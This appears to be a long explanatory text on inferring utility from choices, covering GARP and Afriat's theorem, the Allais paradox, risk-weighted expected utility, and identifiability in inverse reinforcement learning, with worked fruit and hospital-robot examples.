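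The example depends on buying fruit by weight. Suppose the shop sells only whole pieces, at $3 and $2, and Nina has $3. She can afford one apple, one banana or nothing. Her change is worthless to her because it won't buy half a banana. If her utility is the number of pieces she takes home, the apple and the banana tie in both weeks. Dziewulski and colleagues use this case to show that a utility maximiser can violate GARP. If she can spend the change on something divisible, such as petrol, the test works again, even if the researcher never observes how much petrol she buys.

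### Afriat's theorem

GARP is plainly necessary for maximising a utility function of this kind. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that it is also sufficient. For a finite list of purchases of divisible goods at fixed prices, the following statements are equivalent:

1. Some preference ranking, in which there is always a slightly better basket nearby, makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford.
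2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford.

A continuous function has no sudden jumps. A concave function never assigns a mixture of two baskets less than the average of their utilities, so someone who hates mixing fruit does not have a concave utility function. Surprisingly, statement 1 implies statement 3 even though statement 1 mentions neither property. If any such ranking fits the purchases, a continuous and concave function fits them too, so assuming these properties does not rule out any additional sets of purchases.

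The proof constructs the function. It finds a number *u*ₜ for each purchase *x*ₜ, and a positive number λₜ for the worth of an extra dollar at the prices *p*ₜ, such that for every pair of purchases

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

If the purchases satisfy GARP, such numbers exist. The utility of any basket *x* is then the minimum of *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) over all the purchases. Each purchase defines a plane, and the minimum of several planes is continuous and concave.

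Suppose Nina does hate mixing fruit, and her utility is the weight of whichever fruit she has more of. She spends $6 a week, buying three kilos of bananas at the first week's prices and three kilos of apples at the second week's. A concave function also fits both purchases: the smaller of 3*a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is kilos of apples and *b* is kilos of bananas. In the first week, three kilos of bananas give this function a value of 6, and no basket she can afford gives it a higher one. The same is true of three kilos of apples in the second week. A third purchase might not fit this function, but another concave function would then fit all three.

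Her dislike of mixtures never shows in her purchases. To prove that three kilos of apples are strictly better for her than a half-and-half mixture, she would have to buy the apples when the mixture was cheaper. But the mixture always costs the average of three kilos of apples and three kilos of bananas, so the bananas would be cheaper still, and her purchase would also show that she strictly prefers the apples to the bananas. To prove the same about bananas, she would have to make the reverse purchase, which would show that she strictly prefers the bananas to the apples. Together, the two purchases would violate GARP, so no utility function would fit them.

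This result is limited to data of this kind. If we offered Nina the mixture directly against three kilos of either fruit, and she strictly preferred the single fruit both times, no concave function would fit. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) also reports infinite data sets that satisfy GARP but fit no concave function. Some assumptions made for mathematical convenience can be tested even on finite data. If Nina buys the same basket of both fruits at two different price ratios, her purchases satisfy GARP, but no differentiable utility function fits them, because her indifference curve must have a kink at that basket.

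### How easily random choices would pass

Real shoppers make mistakes, so economists often measure how far their purchases are from consistency. A common measure, the critical cost efficiency index, relaxes GARP by counting a rejected basket only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) defines the index as the largest *e* at which the purchases pass. When Nina bought the more expensive fruit twice, she spent $3 each time, and the rejected fruit would have cost $2. The contradiction disappears once *e* falls to 2/3, which is therefore her index. Fully consistent purchases have an index of 1.

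A high score means little if a low score was unlikely. The power of a test is the probability that an agent choosing at random would fail it. With three fruits, an agent that must choose one from each pair at random passes 75% of the time. The power is therefore only 25%, and a pass gives us very little reason to think that the agent ranks the fruits. With five fruits, the power is about 88%.

We can calculate the power by hand for Nina's two weeks of shopping. She spends $6 each week, so she can buy up to two kilos of the more expensive fruit. The two budget lines cross at 1.2 kilos of each fruit, and she violates GARP only if she buys more than 1.2 kilos of the more expensive fruit in both weeks. If she picks a point on each line at random, with every point equally likely, she exceeds 1.2 kilos with probability (2 − 1.2)/2 = 0.4 each week, and in both weeks with probability 0.4 × 0.4 =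 0.16. A shopper with no preferences would therefore pass 84% of the time, so if 90% of real shoppers passed, that would be weak evidence that they maximise anything.

More observations make random purchases much less likely to pass. If Nina faced each set of prices twelve times, random purchases would avoid a violation only if, at one or both sets of prices, she never bought too much of the more expensive fruit. The probability is 1 − (1 − 0.6¹²)², or about 0.4%.

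But extra observations are useless if the budget lines don't cross. If Nina had $12 to spend in the second week instead of $6, she could afford everything she could have bought in the first week. Nothing she bought in the second week would have been affordable in the first, so her purchases could not contradict each other. Household records can have the same problem when incomes grow faster than relative prices change, and a perfect score on such data is compatible with any behaviour.

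For larger data sets economists usually estimate power by simulation, a method that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. A computer repeatedly draws random purchases on the budgets people actually faced, and the researcher counts how often these purchases violate GARP. The result depends on how the purchases are drawn. If Nina chose at random but only from the middle half of each budget line, the power of her two-week test would fall from 16% to 9%.

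### Twenty-five rounds with 1,182 households

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, avoided the problem of uncrossed budgets by setting participants' budgets themselves. They recruited people from a panel of Dutch households, 1,182 of them according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the study. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. Only one account, chosen at random, would pay out, so each choice was a decision under risk.

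A computer drew a budget line at random for each round. According to the online appendix by Choi and colleagues, every line met both axes at 100 tokens or fewer, and at least one axis at 50 or more. One line might allow up to 90 blue tokens or 45 red ones, and the next might allow 40 blue or 80 red. Lines like these cross often. With only two goods, any violation of GARP includes one between just two purchases, so checking the 300 pairs among the 25 rounds is enough. The participants therefore had many opportunities to contradict themselves.

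Choi and colleagues found that consistency varied markedly both within and between social and economic groups. People whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth. The association held up when the researchers controlled for several other possible explanations. This suggests that the scores measured more than noise, though it does not show that consistency makes people rich.

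The scores don't measure whether a participant's goals made sense. Someone who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would be perfectly consistent, even in rounds where red tokens were half the price, because a utility function that counts only blue tokens fits those choices. Passing also doesn't show that someone maximises *expected* utility, because that claim rules out further choices.

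### The Allais choices

The coin-flip version of the Allais paradox in the first section showed that many people violate the independence axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the usual version, which makes it easier to see exactly what expected utility rules out. This version has four lotteries, each with 100 equally likely tickets.

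| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them millionaires for certain. But most also prefer D to C, since a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Write *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₅ for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. For an expected utility maximiser, preferring A to B means that

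*u*₁ > 0.89*u*₁ + 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀, and so 0.11*u*₁ > 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀.

Preferring D to C means that

0.10*u*₅ + 0.90*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁ + 0.89*u*₀, and so 0.10*u*₅ + 0.01*u*₀ > 0.11*u*₁.

These two results contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, and the derivation doesn't assume that more money is better. The table shows the source of the contradiction. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they don't affect either comparison. On the other eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

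Someone who ranks A above B and D above C has not chosen in a circle, so we can assign numbers to the four whole lotteries that fit this ranking. The Allais choices exclude only functions that assign numbers to the prizes and then average them, weighted by probability. One strict choice from each pair gives four possible patterns. Expected utility permits two of them, A with C and B with D, so someone who chose at random would satisfy it half the time.

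The economist Matthew Rabin proved another awkward consequence of expected utility in 2000. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however much money she had. If she maximises expected utility, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, even a billion dollars. If an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, her refusal of the small bet at every level of wealth implies that its value falls by at least an eleventh for every $210 she gains. Those shrinking values add up to a finite sum, so even an unlimited fortune has limited value to her. Many people would refuse the small bet and accept the large one. If they would do so at every level of wealth, no utility function of this kind fits their choices.

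### Pettigrew and Buchak on caring about risk

The philosopher Lara Buchak concludes from cases like these that expected utility theory leaves out something people may reasonably care about. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rival theories, she describes a miser who values each dollar as much as the last but still dislikes gambles with a wide spread of prizes. Expected utility theory can account for the miser's avoidance of these gambles only by assigning a utility function in which each extra dollar is worth less than the last, although the miser may sincerely report valuing them all equally.

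Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function *r*. To value a lottery, we start with the utility of its worst prize. For each better prize, we add the increase in utility over the prize below it, multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least that better prize. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements that happen only in the luckier cases count for less. With this second function and *u*₀ = 0, *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₅ = 2, lottery A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. An agent with these values prefers A to B and D to C, as most people do.

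Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argued that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The simplest example counts regret as part of the outcome. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than getting nothing when there was never much hope, so we might describe the losing outcome in B as "$0 and regret". If that outcome has utility −10, the expected utility of B is 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.99, just below A's. D still has a higher expected utility than C, 0.20 compared with 0.11, so the contradiction is gone. A more general method describes each prize together with the lottery it came from. We can then give "$1 million from lottery B" and the other prizes in B whatever utilities make B's expected utility equal to Buchak's value for B.

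There is a good case for including the risk an agent took in the description of an outcome. If that risk matters to her, a description that mentions only dollars is incomplete, and it would be odd to criticise expected utility theory for a wrong answer based on that description.

Pettigrew also holds that only expected utility maximisers are rational. One argument for this view goes back to Bruno de Finetti, whose work he cites. It treats an option's value as an estimate of the utility the option will bring. Suppose a coin toss gives utility 1 on heads and 0 on tails. An agent with *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives heads probability 1/2 but values the toss at 1/4. Read as estimates, both numbers are guesses about the same quantity, which is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. She would be more accurate either way if she changed both to 3/8, because her total squared error would fall from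 0.8125 to 0.78125 on heads and from 0.3125 to 0.28125 on tails.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2015) replied that these arguments fail, but conceded that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory. The argument from accuracy works only if the 1/4 is an estimate. On her theory it needn't be one, because the risk function expresses how much weight the agent gives to worse cases compared with better ones. The agent may expect an average utility of 1/2 from the toss and still value it less than a sure 1/2.

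The encyclopedia entry gives two reasons to doubt redescription: it threatens to make the theory trivial, as Dreier had warned, and it requires preferences over impossible lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, including an even chance of "$0 from lottery B" and "$1 million from lottery A". No such lottery could exist, because a prize from lottery B must have the probability that B gives it. Utilities assigned to the redescribed outcomes may still fit the agent's choices, but the theorem can't derive those utilities from choices she could make.

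Regret may also be the wrong description. The miser may feel no regret when she draws the losing ticket. She dislikes the spread of B's prizes, which is a feature of the whole lottery and not of what happens to her on one ticket. Attaching that dislike to the prizes gives the right choices, but it seems to put her concern in the wrong place.

We can settle part of this dispute by checking which choices each theory rules out. Suppose two lotteries have 100 tickets each, and 89 of the tickets pay $5 million in both. The other eleven each pay $1 million in the first lottery, while in the second, one pays nothing and ten pay $5 million. If the prize on the 89 tickets rises to $10 million in both, then on Buchak's theory, with outcomes described in money, the value of each lottery rises by *r*(0.89) × (*u*₁₀ − *u*₅), where *u*₁₀ is the utility of $10 million. So nobody who follows her theory can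 switch from strictly preferring one lottery to strictly preferring the other, whatever their attitude to risk. If we choose utilities for the redescribed outcomes only to match Buchak's values, expected utility also rules out the switch, but only because her theory does. If we let a prize's utility depend on its lottery in any way we like, expected utility allows the switch, along with any other ranking of the lotteries that contains no cycle.

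## Find the other utility functions that fit the same choices

Even a claim that rules out nearly every pattern of choice can leave many utility functions that fit the remaining patterns. Some of these express the same preferences in different units, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Others imply that the agent has different goals or beliefs, and may predict different choices as soon as something changes. How many functions fit depends on the kind of choices we have seen.

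### With and without gambles

As with the ordinal utilities in the first section, choices without risk determine the numbers only up to an increasing transformation, which is any rule that keeps them in the same order. If utilities of 4, 3 and 0 for the apple, banana and cherry fit an agent's choices, so do their cubes, 64, 27 and 0. The step from cherry to banana is three times the step from banana to apple in the original numbers, but it is the smaller step in the cubes. We therefore can't learn from these choices which improvement matters more to the agent.

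For the same reason, purchases can't show whether a shopper gets less out of each extra kilo. Suppose her utility is kilos of apples times kilos of bananas. With one kilo of bananas in the basket, every extra kilo of apples adds 1. If we square the function, each extra kilo adds more than the last, and if we take its square root, each adds less. All three functions rank all baskets in the same order, so she would buy the same baskets whichever one she had.

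Choices between gambles rule out most of these alternatives. Suppose an agent can have either a banana for certain or a 60% chance of an apple and otherwise a cherry. If its utilities are 4 for the apple, 3 for the banana and 0 for the cherry, the gamble has an expected utility of 2.4, which is less than the banana's 3. If we square the utilities, the gamble has an expected utility of 9.6, which is more than the banana's 9. A strict preference either way therefore rules out one of the two functions. Ramsey's method of finding the probability at which the agent is indifferent leaves only the scale and the zero point free. A few choices only narrow the utility to a range. If the apple is 4 and the cherry 0, an agent that prefers the banana to the 60% gamble but not to an 80% one could have any banana utility between 2.4 and 3.2.

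Even this result depends on how we assume the agent evaluates gambles. An agent that takes the square root of each number before averaging will make the same choices with 16, 9 and 0 as an agent that averages 4, 3 and 0 directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a unique scale only among functions whose plain average the agent maximises.

### Trading belief against utility

So far the agent and the observer have agreed on the probabilities. If the agent is betting on the weather, we have to infer both its beliefs and its utilities from the same choices.

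Suppose the agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow, and its utilities for the fruits are 4, 3 and 0 whatever the weather. A second description gives rain a probability of 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, and multiplies every utility by 3/4 if it rains and by 3/2 if it stays dry.

| Bet | Probabilities 1/2 and 1/2, same utilities in both states | Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, utilities multiplied by 3/4 and 3/2 |
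|---|---|---|
| Apple if it rains, cherry if dry | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2 | 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 0 = 2 |
| Cherry if it rains, banana if dry | 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 1.5 |
| Banana whatever happens | 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 3 | 2/3 × 2.25 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 3 |

The columns agree for every possible bet, because 2/3 × 3/4 and 1/3 × 3/2 both equal 1/2. Choices reveal only the product of a state's probability and the utility of a prize in that state. We could also give rain a probability of 9/10 if we multiplied the utilities by 5/9 for rain and by 5 for dry weather.

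Savage's theorem recovers a single set of probabilities because it assumes the same utility function in every state. That assumption is plausible for fruit, but less so for an umbrella or a fire insurance payout. Suppose a homeowner will pay at most $300 for a policy that pays $10,000 if her house burns down. She may think the chance of a fire is 3% and value a dollar equally whether or not the house burns down, or she may think the chance is 1% and value a dollar about three times as much after a fire.

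Paying her for accurate forecasts doesn't show which description is right. Suppose the payment scheme would get honest answers from someone who values money equally in both states. She would answer 3% under either description, because if money is worth more to her after a fire, so are the payments, and that raises her answer to 3%. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't help either. If "$10,000 after a fire" is its own outcome, it occurs in only one state, so her choices can't separate its utility from that state's probability.

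### Rewards along a path

Many agents act over a series of steps. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent maximises the total, with each step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. Researchers who train such agents sometimes add extra rewards along the way to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer, now called potential-based shaping, starts from any function Φ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state. The new reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in *s′* is

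*R′*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ is 0 for any state in which the run ends.

Suppose a hospital robot starts at a loading dock. It can go down a corridor to a ward, where a delivery earns 10, or straight to a cupboard, which earns 6. Either destination ends the run. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 4 at the dock and 20 in the corridor.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
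|---|---|---|
| Dock to corridor | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 4 = 14 |
| Corridor to ward | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Dock to cupboard | 6 | 6 + 0 − 4 = 2 |

Under the original rewards, the ward route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the cupboard 6. Under the shaped rewards, the ward route is worth 14 + 0.9 × (−10) = 5 and the cupboard 2. Both totals have fallen by 4, the potential of the dock, so the robot still goes to the ward. The total falls by 4 on every path, because the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. But someone who read the shaped rewards as the robot's likes and dislikes would conclude that it dislikes making deliveries.

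If the added rewards don't cancel, the optimal policy can change. Suppose the robot can also step back from the corridor to the dock, and an engineer adds a bonus of 5 to the original rewards for every entry into the corridor, with nothing subtracted for leaving. Going straight to the ward now earns 5 + 9 = 14. Walking in and out of the corridor forever earns 5 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 26, so the robot never delivers anything. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to additions that don't have the potential-based form. They also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any change to the rewards other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may make a worse policy optimal.

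### When zero reward fits

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). For the robot, let *x* be the ward reward and *y* the cupboard reward, and keep the reward for entering the corridor at 0. The robot's choices are then optimal whenever 0.9*x* ≥ *y*. The pairs (10, 6), (10, −50) and (−1, −5) all satisfy this condition. So does (0, 0), because every route then earns zero reward.

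Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no amount of further observation can rule out this last possibility, so they require an inference method to find the right reward function only when the true one isn't constant. They also count (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) as the same reward function over four states, because an agent whose run never ends behaves identically under both in every environment.

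The rest of the ambiguity comes from seeing too little of the robot's behavior, and Amin and Singh show that well-chosen environments can remove it. Suppose we install a lift at the dock that reaches the ward with probability *q* and otherwise breaks down, which ends the run with no reward. With the corridor closed, the robot takes the lift if *qx* is greater than *y*. If it switches from the cupboard to the lift at *q* = 0.6, *y* must be 0.6 times *x*. This is Ramsey's method, applied to the robot's movements instead of stated preferences. Each trial can halve the range of possible values for *y*/*x*, so ten trials can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. In general, if the experimenter can arrange any transitions between the states, a small, logarithmic number of environments is enough.

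### Mistakes as evidence

The lift experiment relies on a robot that always acts optimally. Real data often come from people who make mistakes, or who compare examples of behaviour instead of acting themselves. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The table gives some of their results for a single environment. It omits the rewards of steps that could never occur, which none of these kinds of data can reveal.

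| What we observe | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any reward function with the same best actions |
| Noisy actions, with mistakes less likely the more they cost | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of one action |
| Error-free comparisons of partial paths | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |
| Noisy comparisons of partial paths, with errors less likely the bigger the difference | Nothing |
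| Choices between lotteries over complete paths | The scale, and shaping with the same potential at every starting point |

Comparisons with errors can reveal more than comparisons without them, because the frequency of errors shows how far apart two options are. Skalse and colleagues use a standard model in which the chance of choosing the better of two options is 1/(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where *d* is the difference in value and β measures how reliable the chooser is. If β is 1, a noisy robot takes the ward route, worth 9, over the cupboard, worth 6, about 95% of the time. If the ward reward were 7, the route would be worth 6.3, and the robot would take it only 57% of the time. A robot that made no errors would take the ward route every time in both cases.

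The robot's noisy actions still don't reveal shaping, because the shaped totals of 5 and 2 differ by 3, just as the original totals do. Comparisons of partial paths do reveal it. For example, we can ask someone to compare the step from dock to corridor with doing nothing. The two are equal under the original rewards, but the step is better by 14 under the shaped rewards.

This extra information comes from assuming we know exactly how mistakes depend on value. If we double all the rewards and halve β, every choice frequency stays the same, so noisy choices fix the scale only if we already know β. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that any realistic model of how people's choices relate to their preferences will be wrong to some extent. For example, most inference methods assume that people are indifferent to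 risk and discount the future at a constant rate, though a lot of evidence contradicts both assumptions.

A small error in the model can distort the inferred goal. Suppose the robot's true γ is 0.5. The ward route is then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot goes to the cupboard for 6. An observer who knows the cupboard reward but assumes a γ of 0.9 will conclude that the ward reward is at most 6.7, when it is actually 10. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues confirmed empirically that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

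### Three planners, one policy

The problem gets much worse if we assume nothing about how well the agent pursues its goals. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. The paper supposes that the observer already knows the person's complete policy, and so can predict every action and would learn nothing from watching further.

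Suppose the policy is to take an apple whenever there is a choice between an apple and a banana. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for taking the apple | Reward for taking the banana |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Takes the apple whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

We can build these pairs for any policy without randomness. In the first, the planner maximises Shah's function, which rewards whatever the policy does. The second reverses the signs of all the rewards and has the planner minimise them. In the third, the planner contains the whole policy and ignores the rewards, so it fits any reward function. For example, we could say that the person values bananas above everything else and chooses wrongly every time.

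The three pairs are equally good for predicting the person's choices, but not for helping the person. An assistant that believed the first pair would bring apples, and one that believed the second would bring bananas. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show how badly such an assistant can do. An assistant's regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, some reward function will give it at least half the largest possible regret.

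These results don't contradict Amin and Singh, who could recover the reward function because they assumed that the agent was optimal in every environment. Without that assumption, observing the agent in a new environment shows us more of its policy, but we can extend each of the three pairs to fit what we see.

### What simplicity can repair

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, which works well if we already know the planner. Suppose we have watched the robot start from a hundred different rooms and take the shortest way to the ward each time. A reward function with a separate entry for the right move in each room fits, and so does one that gives 10 for reaching the ward and nothing for anything else. The second is much shorter, and unlike the first, it lets us predict what the robot will do from a new room. It's a reasonable guess, though it may be wrong if, for example,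 the robot is really heading for a charging point next to the ward. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use simplicity in a similar way for agents they assume are close to optimal.

Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward function doesn't work if the planner is unknown too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If we have such a program for the pair we consider correct, a few extra lines will apply the planner to the reward function to produce the policy, and a few more will turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. So none of the three can be much more complex than the correct pair, or than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing the signs in the correct pair also takes only a few extra lines, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether the person wants something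 or wants to avoid it.

They also argue that the correct pair is probably much more complex than these three. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A planner that describes people accurately has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Some of that information isn't in the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. People whom researchers asked about the Allais choices gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part a conjecture, since nobody has precisely defined a reasonable pair.

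The length of a program depends on the programming language, and there is a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0. But choosing that language would require already knowing the correct pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, since each puts nearly all the complexity on one side. But it would still allow a pair that treats the policy as reward in half of the situations and as planner in the other half, which is no more sensible than those three.

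People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, which they could not have learned from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. An inference method would need some of them built in.

### When we know the goal

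The reverse problem is easier. If we know what an agent wants, and the agent reliably gets it, we can learn a lot from its behaviour about how it understands the world. Levine explains a theorem of this kind by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, using the example of an agent that chooses between two medical treatments.

Suppose treatment A always cures patients with a certain gene and never cures anyone else, while treatment B cures a proportion *b* of all patients. The agent gets utility 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. We choose patients so that a proportion α have the gene, and tell the agent α but not which patients have it. A's expected utility is then α and B's is *b*, so an agent that knows *b* will switch from B to A when α rises above *b*. If it switches at 0.3, we can infer that B cures 30% of patients, even if we have never seen B used.

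The agent doesn't have to be perfect. If its cure rate is always within 5 percentage points of the best possible, it must switch within 0.05 of the true value, so *b* is between 0.25 and 0.35. Richens and Everitt proved a general result for agents that perform this well under a wide range of changes to their environment, if they are told about each change. Apart from rare coincidences, one can use such an agent's choices to work out an approximate model of what causes what among the things that affect its utility. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it, and at zero regret the model is exact.

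Their theorem covers decisions that don't affect the rest of the environment, so the agent has no chain of consequences to plan. As Levine notes, it also doesn't show whether the agent stores the model in any recognisable form. Richens and Everitt later worked with David Abel to extend the idea to agents that achieve goals with many steps. If a goal consists of *n* sub-goals in sequence, the bound on the error in each recovered probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so it halves if the agent can handle four times as many sub-goals.

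We can infer the agent's beliefs from these choices only if we know its utility function. Suppose it also dislikes B's side effects and counts them as a loss of 0.2 for every patient. If it believes that B cures half of all patients, B is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to it, and it still switches from B to A at the same point. So we can't tell what it believes about the cure rate without knowing how much it minds the side effects.

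### Which differences change predictions

Changing the scale or the zero point of a utility function over outcomes never changes a prediction. The other differences can, but only in particular situations. The squared fruit utilities give the right choices until somebody offers a gamble. The two descriptions of the homeowner give different predictions if her insurer tells her that the chance of a fire is 1% and she believes it. The most she will pay for the policy then falls from $300 to $100 if she had thought the chance was 3%, but stays at $300 if she had thought it was 1% all along.

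Shaped rewards give the same predictions as the original rewards when the routes change, but not when the discount factor does. If γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the original rewards make the ward route worth 5 and the cupboard 6, so the robot should go to the cupboard. The shaped rewards make the ward route worth 14 − 0.5 × 10 = 9 and the cupboard 2, so it should go to the ward. Choices under a second discount factor can therefore help distinguish between reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a standard model of noisy behaviour, observations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the rewards up to a constant.

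Moving reward between the possible results of an action is more dangerous. Suppose the lift reaches the ward half the time and otherwise stops in the basement. Rewards of 10 for the ward and 0 for the basement make the lift worth 5 on average. Rewards of −100 and 110 do too, so as long as the lift works half the time, we can't tell the two pairs apart from the agent's behaviour. If an engineer repairs the lift so that it reaches the ward 60% of the time, its value becomes 6 with the first pair and −16 with the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in general, a learned reward function may give an action any value at all once the probabilities of its results change, even slightly.

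Two assumptions about the reward function would help us estimate what the repaired lift is worth. If every reward is between 0 and 10, the repaired lift must be worth between 4 and 6. If reaching the ward is worth the same by any route, we can learn something about the lift from trips down the corridor. We could not have inferred either assumption from observations of the unrepaired lift.

Different planners and goals can also lead to different predictions if we have seen only part of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds one particular pair of tens. Instead of folding, she calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he does have them. If we could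 replay the hand with Bob's cards face up, and they were not the tens, Alice should call if she wants the money and fold if she wants Bob to win. But this test assumes that she acts sensibly on what she sees. If she folds, she might still have wanted the money but misread the cards.

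## Decide whether utility explains the choices or only summarises them

Suppose an agent takes a sure banana over a 60% chance of an apple. If we worked out its utilities from its choices between fruits and gambles, then "the banana had the higher expected utility" means only that the agent chose as it usually does, and doesn't explain why. Similarly, a football team's league points can't explain why it won its matches, because the points are calculated from the results, but the skill of its players can.

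### Utility as a record of preferences

Constructivists, a term Buchak traces to Dreier, accept this limitation. They hold that preferences come first and that a utility function is a convenient way of writing them down. Savage presented his own theory in much this way.

A utility function that only summarises an agent's choices is still useful. Three numbers, such as 1 for the apple, 3/4 for the banana and 0 for the cherry, summarise every choice between the infinitely many lotteries over those fruits. The philosopher David Velleman argues that fitting a single pattern in this way makes an agent more intelligible to herself and to others. We learn something when we hear that a puzzling choice follows the same pattern as a thousand ordinary ones, but we don't learn what produced any of them.

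Thoma's *Decision Theory*, which counts Dreier among the defenders of constructivism, sets out an odd consequence of the view. If constructivism is right, advice to maximise expected utility is idle for both Ann, whose preferences meet the axioms, and Bob, who has the Allais preferences. Ann's utilities only summarise what she prefers, so the advice adds nothing to telling her to do what she prefers. Bob has no utility function over sums of money, so he has nothing to maximise.

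Constructivists therefore usually take the advice to mean that one should have preferences that meet the axioms. In Buchak's terms, "given your utility function, maximise its expectation" becomes "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximise". Bob would have to change his preferences to follow this advice, but it doesn't specify how. Coming to prefer either B to A or C to D would be enough.

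Utilities can also help someone whose preferences are incomplete. Ann may be sure that a banana is as good to her as a 3/4 chance of an apple and a 1/4 chance of a cherry, but have no view about a lottery with a 50% chance of an apple, 30% of a banana and 20% of a cherry. The lottery's expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.725, so she should prefer a sure banana, which has a utility of 0.75. She violated completeness until she did this calculation. She can use it to extend her preferences without breaking the other axioms, but not to judge whether the preferences she started from were good.

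### Utility as something in the agent

Realists hold that utility measures something in the agent that helps to cause its choices. According to the lecture notes *Utility*, most people thought so until the early twentieth century, and often identified utility with pleasure, as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill did. Thoma points out that this reading suits a theory of rationality badly, because if rational people maximise their own expected pleasure, nobody can rationally give up some pleasure to make somebody else happy. Modern realists usually take utility to be the strength of a desire, which avoids this problem because people can strongly desire another person's happiness.

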